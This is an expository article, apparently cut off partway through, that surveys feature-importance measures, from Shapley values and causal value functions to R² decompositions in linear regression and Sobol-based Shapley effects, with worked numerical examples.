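# Feature importance by Shapley values and by causal analysis, from linear regression to general models

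## What feature importance asks, and the tools used to answer it

In statistics and machine learning, feature importance refers to measures of how much each input of a model matters. These inputs, or features, can be the regressors in a linear equation, the entries on a loan application or the words of a text. Statisticians have used such measures in linear regression for decades. For more complicated models, much of the recent work relies on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and some also uses models of cause and effect.

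The question is harder than it sounds, even for a model with two inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that takes the season and the temperature as inputs and predicts bike rentals, but whose formula uses only the temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted rentals are ten times the temperature in degrees Celsius, and that the temperature averages 12 degrees over the year and 4 degrees in winter. On a winter day of 7 degrees, the model predicts 70 rentals, 50 below its yearly average of 120. How much did the season matter to this prediction?

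The season did not matter if we are asking what happens to the output when one input changes. If we replace "winter" with "summer" and leave the temperature at 7, the output is still 70. But the season mattered a good deal if we are asking what we can infer from it about the prediction, because someone who knows only that it is winter should expect 40 rather than 120.

Importance can also be measured by how much a feature contributes to accuracy. Removing the season doesn't hurt the forecasts as long as the temperature stays in, but if the temperature is removed, the season could make up part of the loss. The season's share of the accuracy therefore depends on which other features are available. The season also matters to someone interested in causes in the world, because winter makes the days colder and cold days, if the model is right, bring fewer riders.

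These are all reasonable questions, but they have different answers here because season and temperature are correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the disagreement over features like the season the "indirect influence" debate. The debate matters in practice when one feature is a proxy for another, as neighbourhood is for race in redlining.

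### Local and global importance

Local importance concerns a single prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a lender's model, where local scores measure how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Global importance concerns the model's behaviour or accuracy over a whole population. The older Shapley measures are global. They divide up either the R² of a linear regression (the share of variance it explains) or the variance of some other function's output. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) makes the distinction formal by the arguments each score takes: only a local score takes a specific input x.

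Averaging local scores over the population can give a misleading global score, because positive and negative scores cancel. On the 7-degree day the temperature lowers the prediction to 50 below average, and on a 17-degree day it raises it to 50 above. These two effects average to zero, although temperature is the only feature the formula uses. A feature can also have a small global score but matter a great deal for a few individuals. For example, a marker for a rare disease may determine the prediction for the few patients who have it but have little effect on a score for the whole population.

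### Coalition games and the Shapley value

A coalition game has a set of players N = {1, …, n} and a function v that assigns each coalition S of players a number v(S), called its worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes v(S) as what the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He adds that a single number per coalition makes sense only if the players measure utility on one scale and can transfer it freely. Features have no utilities, so for them the condition only requires every v(S) to be in the same unit, such as predicted rentals. By convention, the empty coalition is worth 0.

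How should the players divide v(N), the worth of the full coalition? A natural start is what player i adds on joining a coalition, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which game theorists call the marginal contribution. The trouble is that it depends on who is already there. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to let the players arrive in random order, with all orders equally likely, and to pay each player the average of what he adds on arrival. If P stands for the players who arrive before i, the Shapley value of i is

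φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

Many orders put the same set S ahead of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the n − |S| − 1 players who come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders in this way gives the same value as a sum over subsets:

φᵢ = the sum, over all S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

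Take a game with three players in which v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 8. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 0 |

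Player 1 adds 4 when he arrives before player 2 and 6 when he arrives after, so he adds 5 on average. In the subset formula, he adds 4 to the empty coalition, 6 to {2}, 4 to {3} and 6 to {2, 3}. The respective weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is also 5.

Shapley did not defend his rule by the story about arrivals alone. He proved that it is the only rule to satisfy a short list of axioms, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, states as four:

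- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of the full coalition, φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Additivity: the value in the sum of two games is the sum of the values in each, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

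Under these axioms, a player's share depends on its contribution, regardless of its size. Serrano gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 46 each, one holds 5 and three hold 1 each, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest parties make a majority, so by symmetry each of the three gets a third of the power, even though one has 5 seats and the others have 46. The one-seat parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so they are dummies and get no power.

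The four axioms determine every player's value. Consider a game in which every coalition that includes all of a group T earns an amount c, and every other coalition earns nothing. Players outside T are dummies and get 0. Players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is c divided by the size of T. Every game is a sum of such games (some with negative amounts) in exactly one way, so additivity fixes all the values. The three-player game above is the sum of a game that gives 4 to player 1 alone, one that gives 2 to player 2 alone, and one in which the two earn a further 2 only together. Splitting that last amount equally gives player 1 a value of 5 and player 2 a value of 3, as before.

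Other lists of axioms lead to the same rule. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives three, including a stronger form of efficiency that implies the dummy axiom. It requires the members of T to share exactly v(T) among themselves if only they affect what any coalition is worth. Serrano also reports Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces additivity and dummy with the condition that a player's value depend only on his marginal contributions. Serrano thinks additivity has the least normative content of the four axioms, and critics of Shapley scores for features have concentrated on it.

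### From a model to a game

To apply Shapley values to a model, we treat its features as the players. The prediction f(x) gives v(N), the worth of the full set of features, but the model does not define the worth of the other coalitions. A formula with ten inputs, for example, needs all ten values, so it has no output for the first three features alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the value function v as specifying what it means for a feature to be absent.

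One can refit the model on every subset of features and use each subset's R² as its value in a cooperative game. Most local methods instead keep the one trained model and fill in values for the absent features. Below, x is the input to explain, S is the set of present features, and A is the set of absent features. X is an input drawn at random from the population, and E is the average over such draws.

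The baseline version fills the gaps from one fixed reference input b, say an all-zero input or a typical customer:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_A).

The marginal version averages over values of the absent features from the population, without regard to the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)].

In practice, an analyst takes the rows of a data set, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model on every altered row and averages the outputs. Each row serves as a baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values, because the Shapley value is additive. For a linear model, a single baseline at the mean of the data gives the same result. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each absent feature separately and so also breaks the correlations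 among the absent features.

The conditional version averages over the cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Sundararajan and Najmi compute this from the training data by averaging the model's predictions over the rows that agree with x on every feature in S.

### The do-operator

The causal version needs one more piece of notation. Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution that would result if someone set X to x. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) draws the contrast in these terms.

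*Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) illustrates the gap with two treatments for kidney stones. Here is a version with invented numbers. Of 200 patients, half have small stones and half have large ones. Treatment a cures 90% of the small-stone patients and 60% of the large-stone patients. Treatment b cures 80% and 50%, so it is worse for both groups. But doctors give a to 80 of the large-stone patients and only 20 of the small-stone patients, and they give b to everyone else. In the records, 66 of the 100 patients on a recover (18 with small stones, 48 with large), against 74 of the 100 on b, so b looks better. If all 200 patients had received a, 75% would have recovered, compared with 65% if all had received b.

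The first pair of figures, 66% and 74%, is P(recovery | treatment). The second pair, 75% and 65%, is P(recovery | do(treatment)). Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the do-operator cuts all the arrows that point into the treatment, as *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) explains, so that stone size no longer influences who gets what. With z for stone size, the two quantities are

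P(recovery | a) = Σ P(recovery | a, z) P(z | a),

P(recovery | do(a)) = Σ P(recovery | a, z) P(z),

where both sums run over the values of z. The only difference is the weighting, by the stone sizes of those who received a in one case and of all patients in the other.

The second formula works because the hospital recorded stone size. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies which variables to adjust for in a given diagram. Where no such adjustment is possible, his do-calculus can sometimes derive the effect another way. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) notes that the procedure otherwise reports failure under the stated assumptions.

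### The causal version, and a clash of names

Heskes and colleagues put the do-operator into the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The absent features now take the values they would have if someone set the present features to x_S in the world. This requires a causal model of how the features affect one another.

The four definitions give the following results for the winter day of 7 degrees, with a summer day of 20 degrees as the baseline. The causal version assumes that the season affects the temperature and that the two have no common cause.

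| Version | v(neither) | v(season) | v(temperature) | v(both) | Score of season | Score of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 200 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −130 |
| Marginal | 120 | 120 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −50 |
| Conditional | 120 | 40 | 70 | 70 | −40 | −10 |
| Causal | 120 | 40 | 70 | 70 | −40 | −10 |

Since the value of the empty coalition is not 0 here, the scores add up to v(both) − v(neither). The conditional and causal rows match only because of the direction of the arrow. Heskes and colleagues reverse the arrow in a second example, a model that predicts hotel occupancy and in effect uses only the season. Observing a warm day makes summer more likely, which changes the conditional expectation of the prediction. Setting the temperature does not change the season, so the causal expectation stays at the average.

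The word "interventional" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. An intervention on some of those numbers leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, whatever the causal relations outside the computer, and therefore

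E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_A)].

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, which is why many papers call the marginal version "interventional". Heskes and colleagues instead intervene on the features in the world, and call their version "causal" to distinguish the two. Not every paper follows this usage, so the formula is a better guide than the name. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), for example, uses "interventional baseline" for the causal version, in which the absent features are drawn from their distribution given do(x_S).

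The same caution applies to SHAP, the family of local methods that Lundberg and Lee named in 2017. Janzing and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee define their scores by the conditional expectation but approximate it by the marginal one, on the simplifying assumption that the features are independent. The two expectations are equal under independence but generally differ when features are correlated, as season and temperature are.

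## Importance in linear regression

A linear regression model predicts a response Y from p regressors:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + ε.

The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the prediction when Xⱼ rises by one unit and the other regressors stay the same. The error ε is uncorrelated with the regressors. Most importance measures for this model divide up the variance of Y that the regressors explain. If vⱼ is the variance of Xⱼ and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between Xⱼ and Xₖ, the explained variance is

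Σ βⱼ²vⱼ + 2 Σ βⱼβₖ √(vⱼvₖ) ρⱼₖ,

where the first sum runs over the regressors and the second over all pairs of regressors.

*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) uses this formula to show why uncorrelated regressors pose no problem. Every ρⱼₖ is then 0, so the second sum disappears and each regressor has its own term, βⱼ²vⱼ. For example, two uncorrelated regressors with variance 1 and coefficients 2 and 1 explain a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from X₁ and 1 from X₂. X₂ adds 1 whether it enters the model before or after X₁.

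Now suppose the two regressors have a correlation of 0.5. The explained variance rises to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The extra 2 is the mixed term, which is present only because both regressors affect the prediction and are correlated. The equation doesn't determine how to divide this term between the regressors, and the measures below differ mainly in how they treat it. All figures are amounts of variance, and dividing them by the total variance of Y gives shares of R².

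### Simple measures

A raw coefficient depends on the units of its regressor. If we record height in metres instead of centimetres, its coefficient becomes a hundred times as large. We can remove this dependence by multiplying βⱼ by the standard deviation of Xⱼ and dividing by that of Y, which gives the standardised coefficient. Its square is proportional to βⱼ²vⱼ, which in the example is 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, and leaves out the mixed term.

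The squared marginal correlation is the squared correlation between one regressor and the response, which equals the R² of a model with that regressor alone. X₁ alone explains 6.25, which consists of its own 4, the whole mixed term of 2, and another 0.25 because X₁ partly predicts X₂. X₂ alone explains 4. These add up to 10.25, more than the 7 that the regressors explain together.

Another measure of a regressor's importance is how much it adds when it enters the model last, which the psychologist Richard Darlington called "usefulness" in 1968. Usefulness ranks regressors in the same order as their t statistics. X₁ adds 3 to a model that already contains X₂, and X₂ adds 0.75 to a model that already contains X₁. The total is only 3.75 because neither gain includes what the other regressor could have explained.

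*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) also describes Christopher Achen's "level importance", which measures a regressor's contribution to the average level of Y rather than to its variance. It is the coefficient times the regressor's mean. If X₁ and X₂ have coefficients of 2 and 1 and means of 1 and 10, their level importances are 2 and 10, even though X₁ accounts for more of the variance. Explaining why a city's average rent is so high may require level importance, while explaining why rents differ between flats requires a measure of variance.

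Among the simple measures that don't depend on an order of entry, only the Hoffman–Pratt product adds up to the explained variance when regressors are correlated. It multiplies a regressor's standardised coefficient by its marginal correlation with the response. Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and Pratt defended it with a set of axioms in 1987. In variance units, the product is βⱼ times the covariance of Xⱼ with Y, which gives 2 × 2.5 = 5 for X₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for X₂. With two regressors, it splits the mixed term equally between them.

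Splitting the mixed term equally can give a variable a negative share, because the mixed term can be negative. If we change the second coefficient from 1 to −0.5, the mixed term becomes −1 and the explained variance is 4 + 0.25 − 1 = 3.25. X₁ then gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and X₂ gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. X₁ would account for 108% of the explained variance and X₂ for −8%, although adding X₂ to the model improves the fit.

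This also happens with real data. *A Theory of Attribution* (Feldman, 2007) reanalyses a survey of 601 married people about extramarital affairs. The covariance decomposition, another name for the Hoffman–Pratt product, attributes −10.3% of the explained variance to age and 38.9% to years of marriage. The two variables have a correlation of 0.78 and coefficients of opposite sign. Longer marriages are associated with more affairs, and greater age is associated with fewer once the model accounts for length of marriage. Without age in the model, the share for years of marriage falls to 25%.

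Defenders of the product now treat a negative share as a warning to investigate before drawing any conclusion about importance. Grömping and many others reject the measure altogether because they expect the parts of a variance to be non-negative.

### Averaging over orders of entry

When regressors enter the model one at a time, the gains in explained variance are never negative and always add up to the total. They depend on the order, however. In the example, the order X₁, X₂ gives 6.25 and 0.75, and the order X₂, X₁ gives 3 to X₁ and 4 to X₂. LMG averages over all the orders:

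- X₁ gets (6.25 + 3) / 2 = 4.625.
- X₂ gets (0.75 + 4) / 2 = 2.375.

This is the Shapley value of the game in which a coalition of regressors is worth the variance it explains. For two regressors with variance 1, Grömping's formula for the share of X₁ reduces to

β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ².

The middle term is half of the mixed term, as in the Hoffman–Pratt product. The last term moves some of the variance, in this case 0.375, from the regressor with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller coefficient. As the correlation approaches 1, both shares approach 4.5. Grömping finds this reasonable, because when regressors are perfectly correlated there is no information about which matters more.

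The idea has been proposed many times. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, traces its forerunners to Sewall Wright's path analysis of 1921 and to Dunlap and Cureton, who applied Wright's method to all possible causal paths in 1930. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, whose initials gave LMG its name, proposed the average over orders in a 1980 textbook. William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, although he mainly recommended a slight variant. In 1991 Chevan and Sutherland extended the averaging to other regression models and other measures of fit, calling it "hierarchical partitioning". A year later Stufken pointed out that their proposal was the Shapley value. Budescu's dominance analysis of 1993 assigns the same shares, and in 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at them again, starting from game theory. Grömping attributes this repetition to the lack of an accepted standard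 method, which left psychologists, ecologists and market researchers to work on the problem separately.

Dominance analysis also shows how much a predictor adds at each position of entry, which the average hides. *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) predicts the fuel economy of 32 cars from their number of cylinders, type of transmission and number of carburettors, with an R² of 0.811. The number of cylinders adds 0.726 to R² when it enters first, 0.418 on average when it enters second, and 0.108 when it enters last. The mean of these three, 0.417, is its LMG share, which Budescu calls "general dominance". The share is 0.216 for the type of transmission and 0.178 for the number of carburettors.

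A regressor *completely* dominates another if it adds more to every model that contains neither of them. The number of cylinders completely dominates both of its rivals. For example, it adds more than the transmission does both to an empty model and to one that already contains the carburettors. A regressor can have the higher average without completely dominating its rival, if the rival adds more to some of the models. Grömping nevertheless advises against the most detailed form of dominance analysis, and thinks the effort would be better spent on modelling how the regressors affect one another.

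### Relative weights

LMG requires a fit for every subset of regressors, and each added regressor doubles the number of subsets. Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019), in *Contribution of individual variables to the regression sum of squares*, report that Grömping's software took 0.28 seconds for 12 regressors but could not finish the calculation for 20. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that approximate LMG with less computation.

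The most popular shortcut replaces the correlated regressors with uncorrelated stand-ins. Gibson in 1962 and R. M. Johnson in 1966 showed how to find the set of uncorrelated variables Z₁, …, Zₚ that lies closest to the original regressors. In the example, the result is

X₁ = 0.966 Z₁ + 0.259 Z₂,
X₂ = 0.259 Z₁ + 0.966 Z₂.

If we substitute these into 2X₁ + X₂, we find that Z₁ explains 4.80 and Z₂ explains 2.20. Gibson's measure stops here and credits these amounts to X₁ and X₂. But when the regressors are strongly correlated, each Z may be a poor substitute for its X. J. W. Johnson's relative weights, published in 2000, therefore hand the variance back to the regressors in proportion to their squared correlations with each Z. X₁ gets 0.933 of the 4.80 and 0.067 of the 2.20, or 4.625 before rounding. X₂ gets the remaining 2.375. (Fabbris and Genizi had proposed the same measure before Johnson.)

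These are exactly the LMG shares. Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, proves that the two measures always agree for two regressors. With three or more they are usually close. Johnson and LeBreton saw this as progress, because two mathematically very different methods seemed to measure the same thing. Wallard objects that the agreement follows from simple geometry and doesn't validate either method. He also constructs a third measure, a weighted average of each regressor's first-entry and last-entry gains, and gets very similar results on two data sets of the kind market researchers use. If such a crude average also comes close to LMG, the agreement is weak evidence that any of the three measures captures importance.

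Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, ran the broadest comparison so far of how closely the approximations match LMG. They criticised an influential simulation from 2004 for covering only some of the possible correlation patterns and for producing some correlation matrices that cannot exist. In their own simulation, they drew thousands of correlation patterns for three to ten regressors and paired each with 100 random responses. They compared LMG with several measures, each combining a way of constructing uncorrelated variables with a way of reallocating the variance to the original regressors.

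Relative weights agreed best with LMG's ranking of the regressors when computed from the closest-fitting variables of Gibson and R. M. Johnson. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.94 for three regressors and 0.88 for ten. With principal components instead, τ was close to 0.

Relative weights were less reliable when all the regressors moved together. Every Z then has a similar correlation with every X, so the method pulls all the shares towards the average. Chang and Chen put the threshold at a largest eigenvalue of 1.5√p in the regressors' correlation matrix. For five regressors, this means that one common dimension accounts for about two thirds of their variance. Above this threshold, a 1978 measure by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo came closer to LMG than relative weights did, even though most researchers had abandoned it in favour of relative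 weights.

The older measure, in turn, overrates any regressor that the others predict almost perfectly, whatever the response is. Chang and Chen place the limit at a variance inflation factor of 4p. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing one regressor on the others, so with five regressors (p = 5) the limit corresponds to an R² of 0.95. Where both problems occurred, relative weights still came closer to LMG than the older measure did, but Chang and Chen advise caution.

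The errors can be modest in practice. In a data set of 324 job-performance ratings with seven strongly related regressors, the most important regressor had a share of 21.3% under LMG, 19.1% under relative weights and 22.5% under the older measure. Chang and Chen use LMG as their benchmark throughout, so their results can help an analyst choose a shortcut but not decide whether LMG is the right target.

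### The exclusion criterion

Barry Feldman thinks it is the wrong target. In 2005 he proposed the proportional marginal variance decomposition, or PMVD, which averages the same gains as LMG but gives the orders unequal weights. An order gets a large weight if its early regressors leave little for the later ones to explain. With two regressors, the weight is inversely proportional to the gain of the one that enters last. In the example, these gains are 0.75 for the order X₁, X₂ and 3 for the order X₂, X₁, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

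- X₁ gets 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6.
- X₂ gets 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4.

For longer orders, the weight is proportional to a product with one factor for every step except the last. Each factor is 1 divided by the variance that the remaining regressors will add.

Feldman chose these weights so that a regressor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero. As a regressor's coefficient approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the orders in which it enters last, where it adds nothing. LMG can give such a regressor a nonzero share, as the last column of the table shows. Each cell gives the amounts for X₁ and X₂, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 throughout.

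| Measure | Coefficients 2 and 1 | Coefficients 2 and −0.5 | Coefficients 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared standardised coefficient | 4 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 | 4 and 0 |
| Gain on entering first | 6.25 and 4 | 3.06 and 0.25 | 4 and 1 |
| Gain on entering last | 3 and 0.75 | 3 and 0.19 | 3 and 0 |
| Hoffman–Pratt product | 5 and 2 | 3.5 and −0.25 | 4 and 0 |
| LMG and relative weights | 4.625 and 2.375 | 3.03 and 0.22 | 3.5 and 0.5 |
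| PMVD | 5.6 and 1.4 | 3.06 and 0.19 | 4 and 0 |
| Total explained variance | 7 | 3.25 | 4 |

Grömping compares the measures by four criteria from the literature:

- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a regressor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero.
- Inclusion: a regressor with a non-zero coefficient gets a non-zero share.

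Grömping considers proper decomposition and non-negativity indispensable. PMVD meets all four criteria, and LMG meets all except exclusion. Feldman concludes that only PMVD is admissible, but Grömping disagrees because she doubts that exclusion is always desirable.

Grömping makes her case with two causal graphs for the same three regressors. In the first, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃, and all three influence Y. If we delete the direct arrow from X₁ to Y, the coefficient of X₁ becomes zero, since X₁ adds no information once we know X₂ and X₃. But X₁ still affects Y through the other two, and she sees no reason to give it a share of zero. In the second graph, X₂ influences X₁ and X₃, and all three again influence Y. Deleting the arrow from X₁ to Y also makes the coefficient of X₁ zero, but now X₁ has no effect on Y, and a share of zero is much more reasonable. Both graphs imply a regression equation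 of the same form, so we cannot tell from the regression output alone whether a share of zero is reasonable.

The argument is simpler with two regressors, as in the last column of the table. If X₂ influences X₁, then X₂ is responsible for 1 of the 4 units of explained variance, because part of the variation in X₁ comes from X₂. If X₁ influences X₂, then X₂ is responsible for none of it. LMG gives X₂ 0.5 in both cases. Grömping considers this averaging a sensible precaution when the causal structure is unknown, and she recommends LMG for causal questions. The precaution is questionable, because 0.5 is wrong in both cases. An analyst who knows the causal direction would do better to use the order of entry that matches it.

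Feldman replies that LMG does give credit for indirect effects, but he would rather model them openly. If z influences y and y influences x, he multiplies the share of x's variance that y explains by the share of y's variance that z explains to find z's importance for x. In the last column, if X₂ causes X₁, this method attributes 4 × 0.25 = 1 to X₂, which is the correct amount. He objects that LMG can make a regressor look important merely because it is correlated with others that belong in the model.

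Feldman also gives an axiomatic argument. He interprets an order of entry as a possible ranking of the regressors by importance, and looks for a rule that assigns each ranking a probability. He requires, among other things, that adding an unrelated regressor leave the probabilities for the others unchanged. Only the equal weights of LMG and the weights of PMVD meet his requirements. They differ on whether a regressor that adds nothing when it enters last should get credit for adding something in another order. The theorem therefore narrows the choice considerably, but it gives someone who rejects exclusion no reason to accept PMVD.

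The choice can matter a lot in practice. Feldman uses the same survey to predict how happy respondents were in their marriages. Age has a tiny and statistically insignificant coefficient, but LMG assigns it 19.9% of the explained variance, compared with 4.3% under PMVD. Years of marriage gets 35% under LMG and 59% under PMVD. When Feldman removes age, the LMG share of years of marriage rises to 51%, which he takes as a sign that LMG is too sensitive to the choice of regressors. But Grömping's first graph seems to apply here. A long marriage takes time, so age may well affect happiness through the length of the marriage, and its 19.9% could reflect a real influence.

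Grömping also compared how much the shares estimated by PMVD and LMG vary from sample to sample, simulating 500 data sets with four regressors for each setting. PMVD varied distinctly more than LMG when the regressors were positively correlated. It was slightly more stable under moderate negative correlations and did very well for regressors whose true coefficient was zero. Because these advantages were typically much smaller than the disadvantages, she prefers LMG with respect to variability. The two methods often rank the regressors in the same order, and she suggests that analysts try both.

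In Coleman's summary, LMG suits explanation and PMVD suits prediction. This seems right as far as exclusion goes, because a regressor with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to prediction when the others are available. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) has since extended the proportional approach to general functions with dependent inputs.

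### Objections to dividing R² at all

Some statisticians doubt that any division of R² is worth having. Ehrenberg titled a short 1990 piece "The Unimportance of Relative Importance", and Stufken and Christensen expressed reservations in 1992. Grömping shares some of these doubts, even though she developed much of the software. People often ask for a decomposition because they want to know which regressor to act on, but acting on a regressor can change its correlations with the others. Suppose a new policy sets X₁ independently of X₂ but keeps the variance of X₁ at 1. The mixed term disappears and the explained variance falls from 7 to 5, although both coefficients stay the same. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the shares of the original 7.

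Wallard warns against reading variance shares as effects. Shares are on a squared scale. Two uncorrelated regressors with equal variance and coefficients 2 and 1 get shares in the ratio 4 to 1, but changing the first by one unit has only twice the effect of changing the second by one unit. LMG can even rank a regressor below one with a smaller coefficient. Suppose we add to the original example a third regressor with variance 1, coefficient 1.5 and no correlation with the other two. Its LMG share is 1.5² = 2.25, which is less than the 2.375 of X₂, whose coefficient is only 1. If the coefficients represent causal effects and we can change each regressor separately, the third regressor is a better one to change than X₂, but LMG ranks it last.

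Shabuz and Garthwaite mention another objection, that a regressor's importance in a model should depend on that model alone. LMG also counts what the regressor adds to models that leave out some of the other regressors. An analyst with good reasons to include all the regressors may not care how X₁ would perform without X₂. The objection also applies to PMVD when there are three or more regressors, although PMVD gives more weight to the orders in which the weaker regressors come last.

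In her 2015 review, Grömping concludes that no importance measure has a convincing theoretical basis and that all remain heuristic. She recommends modeling how the regressors affect one another and the response if there is a good theory of the subject. Without one, she would use importance measures only for a rough assessment, but she still considers the regressors with large shares natural candidates for anyone who wants to influence the response.

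## Global importance for arbitrary functions

R² shares measure how well a linear equation fits, so they can miss a feature whose effect is not linear. Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, where the two features are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). Neither feature is correlated with Y, and a linear regression on both has an R² of 0, although together they determine Y completely. A natural remedy is to divide the variance explained by any function of the features, not just a linear one. People who study computer simulations call this global sensitivity analysis. A closely related approach, more common in machine learning, divides predictive accuracy instead.

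### Sobol indices

If the features are independent, we can split any function f with finite variance into one piece for each subset of features. Let m be the average of f. For two features, the pieces besides m are

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − m,
f₂(x₂) = E[f | x₂] − m,
f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − m − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂).

The first two are the separate effects of each feature, and f₁₂ is their interaction. With more features, the piece for a set u is the expected output given those features, minus the pieces for all smaller subsets of u. Because the features are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances σ²ᵤ add up to the variance of f. This is the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA.

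Two indices, both associated with the mathematician Ilya Sobol, summarise these variances for a single feature:

- The first-order index is the variance of the feature's own piece, which equals Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]). We could explain this much of the variance if we knew only Xⱼ.
- The total index adds the variances of all the pieces that involve the feature. It equals the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every feature except Xⱼ.

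Analysts usually divide both indices by the variance of Y, but we leave them as amounts of variance here because those are easier to follow. In the product example, X₂ has mean 0, so E[Y | X₁] = X₁E[X₂] is 0 for every value of X₁. The same holds with X₁ and X₂ swapped, so both first-order indices are 0. All the variance of Y, which is 1, comes from the interaction, so both total indices are 1. The first-order indices add up to 0 and the total indices to 2, so neither sum equals the variance we wanted to split between the features.

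### Shapley effects

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed to treat the division as a coalition game in which a set of features is worth the variance it explains:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]).

The Shapley values of this game are called Shapley effects, a name introduced in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016). In the product example, each feature is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1, so each has a Shapley effect of one half.

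For independent features, the general formula is just as simple. A coalition explains the piece for u if it contains all of u, and otherwise it explains none of that piece. By the reasoning that fixed the Shapley value in the first section, the members of u split σ²ᵤ equally:

φⱼ = the sum, over all u that contain j, of σ²ᵤ / |u|.

The first-order index leaves out a feature's interactions and the total index counts them in full, so the Shapley effect always lies between the two. If Y = 2X₁ + X₁X₂, for example, X₁ has a first-order index of 4, a total index of 5 and a Shapley effect of 4.5. For X₂, these are 0, 1 and 0.5. Owen points out that the two Sobol indices are useful bounds for the Shapley effect in practice because they are comparatively easy to compute.

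The equal split does not show whether the variance came from an interaction or from each feature separately. Two features can each have an effect of one half because they act only together, as in the product, or because their contributions add, as in Y = (X₁ + X₂)/√2. Rabitti and Borgonovo define a separate index for interactions in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*.

### When the features are dependent

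The decomposition breaks down when features are correlated. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show this with a linear function of two correlated normal variables. Take the example from the previous section, Y = 2X₁ + X₂ with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The formulas above give

f₁ = 2.5X₁, f₂ = 2X₂, f₁₂ = −0.5X₁ − X₂.

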